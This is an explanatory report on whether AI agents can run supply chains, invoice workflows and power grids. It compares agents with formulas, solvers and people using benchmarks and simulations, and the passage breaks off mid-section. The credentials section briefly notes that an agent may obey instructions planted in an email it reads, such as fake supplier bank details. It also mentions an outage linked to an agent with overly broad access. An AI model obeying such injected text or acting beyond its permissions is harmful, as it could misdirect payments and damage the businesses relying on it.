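# Central optimisation and concentrated control in systems run by AI agents

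## What does it mean for AI agents to run a complex system?

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes a goal, chooses steps and acts through software tools with limited human direction. Companies already use agents to write code, answer customers and process insurance claims. Consultancies and software firms now propose using them to run complex systems. A complex system has many interacting parts, and a local change can have delayed or distant effects. The usual examples are supply chains, power grids, cloud computing services and markets. An agent runs such a system when it repeatedly chooses the system's actions as conditions change, rather than only advising the people who choose them.

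### The agent loop

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes an agent as a language model inside a loop. The model plans how to make progress on a task. Surrounding software turns the plan into an action, such as a database query or a purchase order, and returns the result to the model. The model checks the result against the goal and plans again. A program that passes each incoming document through a language model once and files the summary has no loop, so Reid and colleagues do not count it as an agent.

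Chess engines, self-driving cars and rule-based automation had this loop before language-model agents did, as Reid and colleagues point out, but language-model agents can take on a wider range of tasks. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a joint body of four British regulators, also counts systems without a language model as agents if they take in data, make decisions and act. DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) ranks agents on five levels of autonomy, from a tool that responds to single requests up to an actor that manages resources with little human help. It places most current deployments in the lower middle of this range, as assistants that propose steps or operators that handle one bounded workflow after a person authorises it.

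### A warehouse that reorders stock

A warehouse selling swimwear has to decide every week how much to order. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) breaks this problem into a repeating sequence. The agent reads the stock on hand, past demand and past orders, then places a new order. Shipments from earlier orders arrive, customers buy, and unsold stock carries over to the next week.

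The *objective* is the quantity or goal that a system is told to raise, lower or reach. Here it is total profit, which Baek and colleagues define for each period as

profit = (margin × units sold) − (holding cost × units left over).

Suppose the margin is $4 a unit and storage costs $1 a unit each week. The warehouse has 60 units, 40 more arrive, and customers ask for 90. It sells 90, keeps 10 and earns $350. If customers ask for 130, it sells all 100 units, earns $400 and turns away 30 buyers. With immediate delivery and a stable pattern of demand, the best target is enough stock to satisfy every buyer in four weeks out of five. That fraction is the margin divided by the sum of the margin and the holding cost, so a higher margin justifies holding more stock.

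A *constraint* is a limit that every acceptable plan must respect, no matter how profitable breaking it would be. *Ask, Clarify, Optimize* (Duan, Hu and Jiang, 2026) lists cash, storage space, minimum order quantities and delivery schedules as typical constraints for a small retailer.

*Feedback* is information about the results of earlier actions that reaches whoever or whatever chooses the next one. In a warehouse, it comes late. In one of the settings that Baek and colleagues tested, each order was equally likely to arrive after one, two or three periods or never, and the only delivery information the decision-maker had was the promised time. An empty shelf could therefore mean that the last order was too small, the truck was slow or the shipment was lost, and each of these calls for a different response.

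A single warehouse can manage with one agent, but a retailer might use several to forecast demand, book freight and monitor cash. An *orchestrator* is an agent or program that shares information or assigns work among other agents. Some orchestrators mostly just forward requests to the right specialist. *Central optimisation*, a stronger arrangement, means choosing the actions of many parts together, from one place, to serve one objective. Not every large operation needs it. Baek and colleagues observe that firms can generally manage the stock of each item separately. Deciding jointly makes more sense when the items compete for something scarce, such as shelf space or cash.

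### Scripts, solvers and agents

The simplest way to automate the warehouse is a fixed script that orders enough stock to get back to 200 units whenever the level falls below 50. The script follows the same rule in June and November, so a person has to rewrite it when swimwear goes out of season.

A mathematical solver computes the best plan it can find for a problem stated in full. Stating the problem in full is the hard part. According to Duan and colleagues, a solver needs the holding cost, the delivery time, the pattern of demand, and whether customers wait or go elsewhere when an item is out of stock. In small businesses, much of this information exists only in the manager's head. Their system uses a language model to question the manager until it has filled in a table of twelve parameters, then passes the table to a solver. In tests with a simulated manager, this cut inventory costs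 by 32.1% compared with letting GPT-4o choose the orders. Giving GPT-4o the exact parameters brought no statistically significant improvement, which suggests that its weakness was calculating under uncertainty. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the gap may be a different size with current models.

An agent can contain a solver or overrule one. Baek and colleagues compared these arrangements on 1,320 test cases, some synthetic and some drawn from the sales records of the clothing chain H&M. A score of 1 would mean meeting all demand with no units ever left over. A standard ordering formula scored 0.445, an agent working alone scored 0.494, and an agent that could override the formula's recommendation scored 0.538.

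The averages don't show that the formula and the agent that could override it did better under different conditions. The formula subtracts undelivered orders from its target and cannot detect lost orders, so it keeps counting goods that will never arrive. Where deliveries were unreliable, it scored 0.154, against 0.385 for the agent that could override it. The agent could also respond to changes in demand. In one case, average demand doubled from 100 to 200 units, and within two periods of the first jump the agent had raised its forecast to about 220. But where demand varied randomly around a fixed average and deliveries were predictable, the formula scored highest, with 0.802, against 0.771 for the agent that could override it and 0.653 for the agent working alone, partly because the language model treated random variation as trends.

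The agent working alone also responded weakly to changes in the objective. When Baek and colleagues changed the costs so that the ratio described above rose from 0.50 to 0.95, the share of periods in which the agent held surplus stock rose only from 0.736 to 0.764. With the formula, that share rose from 0.470 to 0.597. The agent used Gemini 3 Flash, a small model that Google has since superseded, but the result is still a warning that an agent can receive a correct objective, costs included, and give those costs too little weight.

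### The two claims

Advocates of agents make two claims, often without distinguishing them. The first is that agents will automate multi-application tasks, which require reading from and acting in several programs. In the warehouse, this means checking the stock database, reading a supplier's email, raising an order in the purchasing system and releasing the payment. The World Economic Forum's *Frontier Technologies in Industrial Operations* (2025), written with Boston Consulting Group (BCG), states that teams of specialised agents "can automate entire processes end-to-end". On a modest scale, the insurer Allianz already uses seven agents to gather evidence and process claims for spoiled food, according to the DRCF.

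The second claim is that agents will optimise whole systems. The World Economic Forum describes "meta agents" that would direct specialist agents across a factory and, in the long term, automate entire supply chains. BCG's *From Copilots to Enterprise Transformation* (2026) predicts a similar shift, in which the share of planners' effort spent running routine plans falls from 70% now to 30% by 2030 and 5% by 2035 as agents take over. In BCG's example, a supplier misses a delivery. Overnight, agents compare substitute supplies, changes to the production sequence and partial shipments by their effect on revenue, cost and service, and by seven in the morning a manager has a costed recommendation. A shorter BCG article contrasts this single pass, which "optimizes for the whole enterprise", with the usual rounds of negotiation between departments.

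*Why supply chains are shifting from rigid systems to adaptive networks* (Johar, 2026) describes the widest role for agents. Leaders would state their objectives, constraints and tolerance for risk in conversation, and agents would turn them into coordinated action across partner companies and countries. Yet Johar also writes that constant disruption rewards "optionality over optimization". This is in tension with having agents coordinate action across the network, because a plan tuned closely to one forecast usually has less slack to absorb a bad surprise.

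The two claims need separate evidence. Agents could fill in every purchase order correctly and still make a supply chain less stable if many of them over-order in response to the same shortage. Experiments on simulated supply chains can reveal this instability, but success with forms and payments would not.

The people making the claims also have something to sell. BCG advises companies on this kind of change, and its 2026 document features two of its own software products. The document projects inventory reductions of 15% to 30%, citing BCG's own case experience. Johar is the chief executive of Avathon, an industrial AI company. Deloitte, another consultancy, repeats a forecast by the research firm Gartner that by 2030 half of all supply chain software spanning several business functions will use agents to execute decisions autonomously. Client stories chosen by a seller are weak evidence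 of what a typical buyer would get, though a commercial interest does not make a forecast wrong.

Some of those stories also use the word "agent" loosely. The World Economic Forum's examples include the steelmaker KG Steel, which cut its furnaces' gas use by about 2% with a deep-learning controller that tests settings in a simulated furnace. That controller is closer to the solver described above than to a general-purpose agent that moves between applications.

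The same organisations acknowledge current limits. The World Economic Forum wrote in January 2025 that meta agents needed further development before real use. In 2026 BCG found that only about 30% of companies reported measurable value from AI in supply chain planning. Reid and colleagues, who consulted firms in several industries, found deliberate coordination among agents "rare" as of mid-2026. The main exception was coding tools that hand sub-tasks to worker agents.

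The advocates also don't always mean that agents will act without approval. BCG expects supply chain teams to verify the agents' plans and usually approve them. A classroom experiment by Baek and colleagues, with 69 participants and three products, gives some support for keeping people that closely involved. Participants either made each final order after reading the agent's advice, or left the ordering to the agent and offered guidance every four periods. The first arrangement scored 0.534, the second 0.464, and the agent alone 0.482. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that better models or better ways of giving guidance could narrow or reverse the gap between the two arrangements.

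### Three meanings of centralisation

A system that agents run can be centralised in three senses, and people make mistakes when they switch from one sense to another in the middle of an argument.

- *Where decisions are computed.* Computation is central when one process chooses the actions of many parts together. The location of the machines is a separate matter: a thousand agents can sit in one data centre and still make a thousand unconnected decisions.
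- *Who supplies the agents.* Supply is central when many users depend on one agent platform, the service through which agents are supplied, connected to applications, given permissions and supervised.
- *Who can change the goal or stop the system.* Control is central when few parties hold that power, whoever built the software and wherever it runs.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, split the word up in a similar way in 2017. He distinguished between how many computers make up a system, how many people or organisations control those computers, and whether the system's interface and data structures behave as a single object. His essay, which appears in FEE's *What Does Decentralization Really Mean*, treats the three as largely independent. The same holds for agents, as two imaginary cases show.

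In the first, a public electricity utility owns one controller that sets the output of every power station in its region. The utility's own engineers built and maintain the controller, so the computation is centralised but no outside supplier has power over the system. The utility's board, a regulator and an elected government may share authority over the controller's goal, and any of them can demand a change. If the utility rented the controller instead, the computation would stay the same, but the company that owned the software might gain the power to alter it or switch it off.

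In the second case, ten thousand firms each run a purchasing agent from the same supplier. Every firm sets its own objective, and no process chooses their orders together, so computation is spread as widely as possible, but supply is completely central. Control is split between the firms and the supplier. Each firm can switch off its own agent or give it a new target, while the supplier can replace the model that all ten thousand agents use, restrict what they may do or close accounts. The agents may also fail together. Reid and colleagues warn that when many agents run from one specification, a single flaw can recur across the whole population. If the shared model misjudged holiday demand, thousands of firms might over-order in the same week, even though no central planner told them to.

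A critic who objects only to central planning would therefore worry about the utility and overlook the ten thousand firms, while one who worries only about dominant suppliers would do the reverse.

Two risks follow. The first is *misspecification*, where the stated objective and constraints don't match what the people responsible want. The warehouse formula leaves out the loss of customers who find the shelf empty and never come back, so an agent that maximises it will ignore that loss. The second is *concentration of control*, where few parties decide what agents may do, what goals they serve and when they stop. The DRCF thinks a "winner-takes-most" market for agents is possible, though it also expects agents to open new markets. The two risks can compound, because a mistaken goal does more damage when one party sets it for many systems and few others can correct it.

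## How well can agents do work that spans several applications?

Settling a disputed invoice is a typical multi-application task. Suppose a supplier bills the swimwear warehouse $12,000 for 1,000 pairs of goggles at $12 each. Only 900 pairs arrived, and a contract amendment had lowered the price to $11, so the warehouse owes $9,900. An agent has to use five programs to work this out and pay the right amount.

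| Program | What the agent does | Permission it needs | How to reverse a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Reads the supplier's demand and later explains the lower sum | Read and send from one mailbox | Send a correction, though the supplier may have acted on the first message |
| Stock database | Looks up how many pairs arrived | Read only | Nothing to reverse |
| Contract store | Finds the price in force on the order date | Read only | Nothing to reverse |
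| Accounts | Marks the invoice as disputed and records a $2,100 reduction | Change one supplier's entries | Post an opposite entry |
| Payment system | Pays $9,900 | Pay approved suppliers up to a limit | Ask for the money back, which may fail |

### Ways into an application

A programming interface, or API, is a set of requests that one program accepts from another. For example, an agent can send an accounts program an invoice number and get back the amount, date and status as labelled fields. If a request fails, the agent usually gets an error code that gives the reason.

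The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024, is a common format for such connections. A small program, the MCP server, connects to an application and publishes a list of tools, such as "look up invoice" or "post credit", with the inputs each one requires. The agent's software passes this list to the model. When the model picks a tool and fills in the inputs, the server carries out the request and returns the result. With a common format, five agent products and twenty applications need one connector each, or twenty-five in all, instead of up to a hundred for the separate pairings. The format does not check the content, so a well-formed request can still carry the wrong amount.

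Many older programs have no API, or have one that covers only some of their functions. An agent can operate these programs through the screen instead. Its software sends the model a screenshot, the model replies with a place to click or some text to type, and a new screenshot shows the result. This works with almost anything a person can use, although the owners of some outside sites dispute an agent's right to do it. It is slower than using an API, and more fragile, because a pop-up window or a moved button can send a click to the wrong place. The model may also overlook a failed payment if it appears only as a line of red text.

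### Credentials, memory, records and undo

Each program accepts requests only from users it recognises, so the agent needs credentials, such as a password or a digital key. The safest credentials cover only what the task requires. Broader credentials let an agent's mistakes do more damage, a concern in the outage linked to Amazon's coding agent Kiro, which a later section covers. They also give outsiders more to exploit. An outsider might send a fraudulent email with new bank details for the supplier, or one containing an instruction to the agent, because language models sometimes follow instructions in text they should only read.

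The agent also needs memory, because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once (its context), and the record of a three-week dispute may exceed that limit. The surrounding software then has to store notes or summaries, and a summary that omits the contract amendment can lead to mistakes later. In ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark that gives agents at least 12 hours on each of 134 tasks, a longer context helped agents retain what they had learned.

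People and agents working on the same invoice need a shared record of its status, not just private notes. Otherwise one agent could be negotiating with the supplier while another, running the weekly payments, sends the full $12,000.

Steps that are hard to undo need planning. If the connection drops just after an agent orders a payment, the agent can't tell whether the payment went through, and trying again might pay the supplier twice. The usual remedy is to give each payment a unique number so that the payment system can ignore a duplicate. It also helps if the agent leaves such steps until last, after it has confirmed the price, quantity and bank details.

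### The arithmetic of long tasks

Suppose each step succeeds with probability *p*, and an error in one step has no bearing on the others. The chance that all *n* steps succeed is

success = *p*ⁿ.

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time. If the agent, another program or a person catches and repairs nine in ten errors, only one step in a thousand is left wrong, and the task succeeds about 90% of the time.

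The disputed invoice might take 20 steps. If an agent got each step right 99% of the time, about 182 of every thousand such invoices would go wrong. If nine in ten errors were repaired, about 20 would go wrong. For a 100-step task to succeed 99% of the time, only about one step in 10,000 could have an unrepaired error.

Real errors are not independent, though. If the agent opens the original contract and misses the amendment, it will calculate, explain and pay a sum based on $12 a pair. Every later step will be consistent with that mistake, so comparing the payment with the agent's own notes won't reveal it. A second copy of the same model may miss the amendment too. Comparing the payment with a price list that the purchasing department keeps separately would be a better check.

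Failures also cluster in particular tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, runs each of its test tasks six times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives results for GPT-5, a model from August 2025, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had had an even chance of success, GPT-5 would have failed all six runs on fewer than 2% of the tasks. When an agent fails a task, running it again is therefore often unlikely to help.

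The simple formula can underestimate how many tasks an agent completes without error when the errors cluster in a few tasks. For example, an agent might make 100 errors across 100 tasks of 100 steps each. About 37 tasks would be error-free if the errors fell at random, but 90 would be if they fell ten to a task. The ten failures may well have a common cause, though, such as one supplier's odd invoice layout, and the agent will repeat them every month until somebody notices.

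The formula also leaves out learning during the task. Agents in *EdgeBench* could submit work to a hidden grader, read the feedback and carry on, and those that built on their experience did better than those that started afresh. However, the benchmark tracks the best score so far, so a bad early attempt doesn't lower an agent's score. A company can't discard a mistake in the same way if it has sent $12,000 to the wrong account.

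### Time horizons

The best-known measure of how agents handle long tasks is the *time horizon*, the task length at which an agent is expected to succeed at a given rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. To estimate an agent's horizon, METR pays professionals to attempt its tasks, averages the times of those who succeed, and fits a curve to the agent's success rate as tasks get longer. The horizon measures difficulty, though people often mistake it for the time an agent can work alone. Agents typically finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do.

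*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure and found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) found that progress had since sped up, with the horizon doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

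The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their length in hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR hired were unusually fast or slow, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

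A 50% horizon is also the task length at which a model fails half the time, so its horizon for reliable work is much shorter. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, gives METR's horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Extending a curve through those two points to 99% gives a horizon of about half a minute. A model with a 27-hour horizon at 50% and a curve of the same shape would have a horizon of about five hours at 80% and six minutes at 99%.

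The 99% figures are only an illustration. METR doesn't publish 99% figures, because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks would distort the result. The curve may also fit short tasks badly. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar pace, which would make today's values out of date within months.

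### Results from real and simulated workplaces

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each is self-contained. Company data on work employees hand to agents is closer to the invoice case. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the rate for tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. The mix of tasks changed over the period, so part of the gain may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate.

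The average hides wide differences between kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed on 75% of tasks that involved complex code for running finished models (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering*). A company that tested its agents on only one of these kinds of work would badly misjudge them on the other.

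Public models succeed half the time on 27-hour test tasks, while OpenAI's agents complete fewer than half of its two-to-four-hour tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated that at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's results were 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as Google's. The ratios are rough because they rest on extrapolation and the companies don't define or time tasks as METR does.

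One would expect a gap in this direction from METR's own account of its tests. The tests have complete instructions and answers that a program can mark, whereas most jobs depend on earlier conversations and familiarity with the project. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. It also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic tests. The disputed invoice allows irreversible mistakes and has unclear criteria for success, both of which a review on the blog emptysqua.re lists among the "messy" features.

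Epoch AI, a research group, tested six models on 11 tasks from its own office work, which requires gathering context and using tools. The tasks included designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and Epoch judged the results by the standards it applies to its staff. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) then tested those two newer models and four others, and none met the standard for an employee.

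A score of 65% on a marking scheme is hard to translate into business results. A draft article that meets two thirds of the criteria may save an editor hours. A payment with the right amount, date and reference but the wrong account number also meets most of its criteria, but it is worse than no payment.

ORGWorld, a benchmark from December 2026, is closer to unattended office work. It places agents in simulated nine-hour workdays in which their responsibilities change and they have to follow the organisation's rules without constant direction. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays*. Of the other 16 models, 13 completed fewer than 20%, so a company that picks a cheaper model could get much worse results than the top scores suggest. Even with the best model, only about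 one five-day week in six would pass without a failed day, assuming each day's result is independent of the others.

There is less evidence about how well agents operate software through the screen. *EdgeBench* includes 19 tasks from finance, education, healthcare and law, each about three days' work for an experienced professional, but it leaves out tasks whose main difficulty is reading and using a screen. This is reasonable for a study of learning, because it separates an agent's ability to learn from its ability to read a screen. But a good score is weak evidence that an agent could operate a company's accounts program that has no API.

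### From test scores to unattended work

The trend in METR's graph is good evidence that agents will complete longer and harder tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how researchers, engineers and businesspeople share the graph online, often to suggest that models may soon replace much of the knowledge workforce. But whether a company can let agents use its payment system unsupervised also depends on how often they fail without anyone noticing, and on how much damage those failures do.

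Tests with checkable answers also leave out some of the hardest parts of a dispute. The purchasing manager may tell the agent to pay quickly because the supplier is about to allocate scarce summer stock, even though the finance director has ruled that nobody pays above the contract price. If the haulier lost the missing goggles, it may be unclear whether purchasing, the warehouse or the insurer should pursue the claim. The agent then has to recognise that the decision is someone else's to make and find out whose. A benchmark can include such conflicts, but its designers have to decide in advance what a good response would be, and experienced managers might disagree about what that is.

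METR's latest tests suggest that judgement is still a weakness. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks are very different from accounts work, so they support only the limited conclusion that skill at problems with checkable answers doesn't carry over evenly to problems without them.

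The scores may understate how useful agents are. Some of the professionals METR hired also gave up, submitted wrong answers or ran out of time, so a fair comparison would be with the error rate of the company's current staff. Some failures are also less serious than others. An agent that stops to ask which contract applies has not finished the job unaided, but a careful clerk would ask too.

Limited human help can also let agents complete much more work. At OpenAI, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, which covers January to July 2026. Those tasks presumably still took less human time than they would have otherwise. But the agents had someone on call, so a company that removed that person could not expect the same results.

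Whether to remove the person depends on how much errors cost as well as how often they occur. Suppose an unattended agent saves $20 of staff time per invoice and an uncaught error costs $500 on average. The agent saves money only if it gets fewer than 4% of invoices wrong. At 99% reliability per step over 20 steps, with no checking, errors would cost about $91 per invoice. If nine in ten errors were repaired, that would fall to about $10, less than the $20 saved. Even then, one unrecoverable payment of $12,000 to a fraudster would cancel the savings from 600 invoices, which is a good reason to keep human approval for large payments and changes of bank details.

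## Can agents run a large system better than the people and rules they replace?

Success with single invoices is weak evidence that an agent can run a whole supply chain well. Whether it runs the chain better than before depends on what it replaces, which might be people using their judgement, a simple rule, or a conventional optimiser such as a mathematical solver. Many published results compare agents only with people, but an agent that outperforms people may not outperform a formula that costs almost nothing to run.

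### The Beer Game

The Beer Game is a classroom simulation that grew out of Jay Forrester's work in the 1950s on production swings at General Electric. Four players run a supply chain: a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, the first three decide how much to order from the next player up the chain, and the factory decides how much to brew. Players pay for the stock they hold and for orders they can't yet fill, and together they try to keep the whole chain's costs down. Shipments typically take two weeks, the players can't talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

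In the standard game, customers buy 4 units a week for four weeks and 8 a week after that. Suppose each player orders enough to replace what it has just sold and to keep one week's sales in reserve. When sales rise from 4 to 8, the retailer orders 12, 8 to replace what it sold and 4 to enlarge its reserve. The wholesaler's sales have risen from 4 to 12, so it orders 20. The distributor then orders 36, and the factory brews 68. A week later the retailer needs only 8, and this cut also grows as it moves up the chain, until the distributor orders nothing.

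This growth in the swings is the *bullwhip effect*. To measure it, researchers divide the variance of the orders a player places by the variance of the orders it receives. A ratio above 1 means the player is amplifying the swings.

Forecasting, ordering in batches, rationing and changing prices all contribute to the bullwhip effect in real supply chains. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026) describes an experiment in which Croson and Donohue removed all four causes. The effect remained, partly because players did not fully count the goods they had ordered but not yet received. Language model agents make the same mistake.

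*When Supply Chains Become Autonomous* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) reports hundreds of simulations in which agents running on the same off-the-shelf model replaced all four players. It compares the agents' costs with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech undergraduates who had played under the same conditions. In the best set-up, which used Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, the agents' costs were 67% below the students'. Older models did much worse than the students, with costs up to five times as high.

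The choice of model mattered most. Switching from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini cut costs by 70%. Giving each agent a fixed budget also cut costs, by 41% for Llama 4 Maverick, 39% for GPT-4o mini and 25% for GPT-5 mini. With a budget, an agent that runs out of stock can't place an enormous order that the next agent up the supply chain would mistake for a surge in demand.

Long and colleagues also added a central orchestrator with access to data from the whole supply chain, which passed selected data to the agents. Sharing the current week's customer demand cut costs by 18% for GPT-5 mini, 25% for Llama 4 Maverick and 38% for GPT-4o mini. Adding five weeks of demand history and an analysis of its volatility helped GPT-4o mini a lot, but the stronger models did worse than with current demand alone. Data on stock levels and goods in transit, which usually helps people, often made the bullwhip effect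 worse.

Each agent still chose its own order and the orchestrator made no decisions, so the experiment measured the value of sharing information. A test of central optimisation would need one process to choose all four orders together.

### Good averages, bad runs

*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 25-week game run 30 times with each model. Total costs varied between identical runs by 13% to 46% of their mean, depending on the model. GPT-5 mini's costs averaged 3,927 but reached 8,644 in its worst run. Qwen-3 4B, a much smaller model, averaged 1,585, with a worst run of 2,847. With a budget and shared data, its costs were up to 80% below the students'.

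The agents' orders still differed from run to run even when Long and colleagues fixed customer demand at 4 units every week. The differences were small at the retailer and grew further up the supply chain and as the weeks went by. If the retailer's agent orders a few units too many in one run, the wholesaler's stock changes, and so does every later order that depends on it. Long and colleagues call this the *agent bullwhip*.

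Long and colleagues asked the model for the same order 10 times and 100 times and used the most common answer, but neither reduced the variation. They conclude that the models lack a stable way of choosing orders, overreact to unfilled orders and neglect goods in transit. Using the most common answer doesn't correct biases like these when they affect most of the answers.

A budget worked better, cutting Qwen-3 4B's average cost by 22% and the variation between runs from 26% to 12%. However, the budget was twice the total customer demand, which a real company would have to estimate in advance.

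Further training of one shared model worked best. The model learned from simulated games at all four positions in the chain, and a copy of it then ran each position using only local information. Its average cost was 952, and its worst run cost 1,353. When the researchers trained a separate model for each position on that position's own costs, the agents did worse than with no extra training. Long and colleagues attribute the difference to cost information from the whole system. But the best version of the shared model also judged each decision by the later costs of the position that made it, so pooling experience from all four positions may have mattered more than sharing one objective.

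### Harder opponents than students

Students are a reasonable stand-in for managers here, since Long and colleagues cite several studies in which the two groups got similar results. But the Beer Game is famous because people play it badly. A more demanding opponent would be the *order-up-to rule*, a standard method in inventory management:

order = target − (stock on hand + goods on order − unfilled orders).

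If the target stays fixed, each player orders what it has just sold, and the swings don't grow. The hard part is choosing the target and deciding when to change it. In the example above, the swings grew because every player raised its target after a single week of higher sales.

Long and colleagues noticed that the newer models often followed this rule without being told to. A few lines of code could also follow it, using very little computing power and behaving the same way every time. The Beer Game results therefore show that agents can beat people, but not whether they would beat this rule with a well-chosen target.

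The inventory experiments described earlier are closer to a fair comparison. In the classroom study by Baek and colleagues, some participants saw only the ordering formula's recommendation before placing each order. They scored 0.466, compared with 0.482 for an agent that saw the same recommendation and had no human help. The difference is smaller than the margin of error, so replacing a planner who uses a formula with an agent that uses one had no clear effect. Both did better than the formula alone, which scored 0.376. The formula estimated demand in a fairly basic way, though, and Baek and colleagues acknowledge that extra statistical methods could help it detect trends and sudden shifts.

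The toughest comparison is with specialists' best published methods. *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (Baek, 2026) tested models on three kinds of problem from operations research, the mathematical study of how to run organisations efficiently: how much stock to order, which job in a queue to serve next, and which products to offer. In the harder version of the test, a model received a description of a class of problems, wrote one algorithm for the whole class, and could not change it after seeing the test cases.

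In all ten classes, the algorithms that OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol wrote on average beat, matched or came within 0.1% of the best published method. Where specialists already knew the exact optimum, the model could only match it. Elsewhere the gains were mostly small, such as 1.3% for a single warehouse with fixed delivery times and 5% for one type of queue. Costs fell by 11% in a network of several warehouses, but that class had only two test cases.

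Baek points out that the model mainly adapted existing methods, and that its training data may have included some of the test problems. The model also did much worse when asked for one algorithm to cover a very broad class of queueing networks. Every problem came with a complete mathematical description, which real managers rarely have.

This is the strongest simulated evidence for AI in operations, but the AI played a different role than in the Beer Game. The model wrote an algorithm once, and ordinary code then made all the decisions. A company that used AI this way would place the same order whenever it had the same data, and its staff could inspect the code before using it.

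### Power grids

A power grid is harder to manage than a supply chain in some respects, because a change in one place alters the flow of electricity almost everywhere at once. Lines overheat if they carry too much power, and voltage has to stay within a narrow range. Engineers use a power-flow simulator to calculate what a change will do before they make it.

In *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026) built an agent that repairs faults on simulated grids. The agent inspects the grid, changes a setting, runs the simulator and checks whether any limits are still broken. In one example, the loss of a line left the voltage too high at two points. The agent lowered the voltage settings of two generators, and the simulator then showed that the voltage was no longer too high at either point.

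The agent fully repaired 17 of 39 scenarios and reduced the number of broken limits from 497 to 237. Its success rate fell as the grids got larger, from 8 of 13 scenarios on a grid with 14 connection points to 3 of 13 on one with 57. The average number of tool calls rose from 13 to 42.5, and on the larger grids the agent sometimes ran out of its 50 allowed steps. The agent used GPT-4o, an old model, so a current one might repair more. The decline with size is still a concern, because real transmission grids can have thousands of connection points.

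For comparison, Rojas and colleagues gave a language model one attempt at each repair without access to the simulator. It fully repaired 3 of the 39. This shows that an agent does better when it can test its repairs and try again, but not how it compares with a grid engineer or an optimiser designed for the task.

*PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) does include a simple rule. It tests whether agents can find the pairs of line failures that would do the most damage to a simulated grid. The grid had 46 lines, which form 1,035 pairs, and an agent could simulate only 80 pairs before naming the worst 20. A computer can easily check all 1,035, but the limit imitates a large grid, where 10,000 lines would form about 50 million pairs.

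| Method | Share of the worst 20 pairs found |
|---|---|
| Simulate the pairs whose lines carry the heaviest loads | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30% |
| Qwen3.5 | 8% |
| Choose pairs at random | 8% |

GPT-5.5 scored worse than the rule, but it could have matched the rule's score by simulating the first 80 pairs in the ranking by load, which was one of the agents' tools. Qwen3.5 effectively relied on a different ranking tool, which worked badly on this grid. Both agents used their full allowance of simulations and submitted their answers correctly, but they did poorly at choosing which pairs to simulate.

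The agents also had a tool for adjusting the generators to make the failures less harmful, but none of the four language-model agents used it. A script that used it reduced the severity of the worst failures by about 8%. These results come from a simplified grid without voltage limits, and OpenAI has released stronger models since GPT-5.5. Still, the fixed rule beat the agents by a wide margin in Mylonas and colleagues' tests, which is a reason to question the claim that agents will outperform fixed rules.

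### Why the solver does the optimising

Charging electric cars is an example of how an agent and a solver can divide the work. Suppose 40 cars use a car park over one day. A schedule that sets each car's charging power every 15 minutes contains 3,840 numbers. No car can charge before it arrives or after it leaves, and the total power can't exceed the site's limit at any time. Giving one car more power may therefore leave less for the others.

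Rojas and colleagues wrote this problem as a single quantity to minimise:

electricity cost + penalty × energy not delivered.

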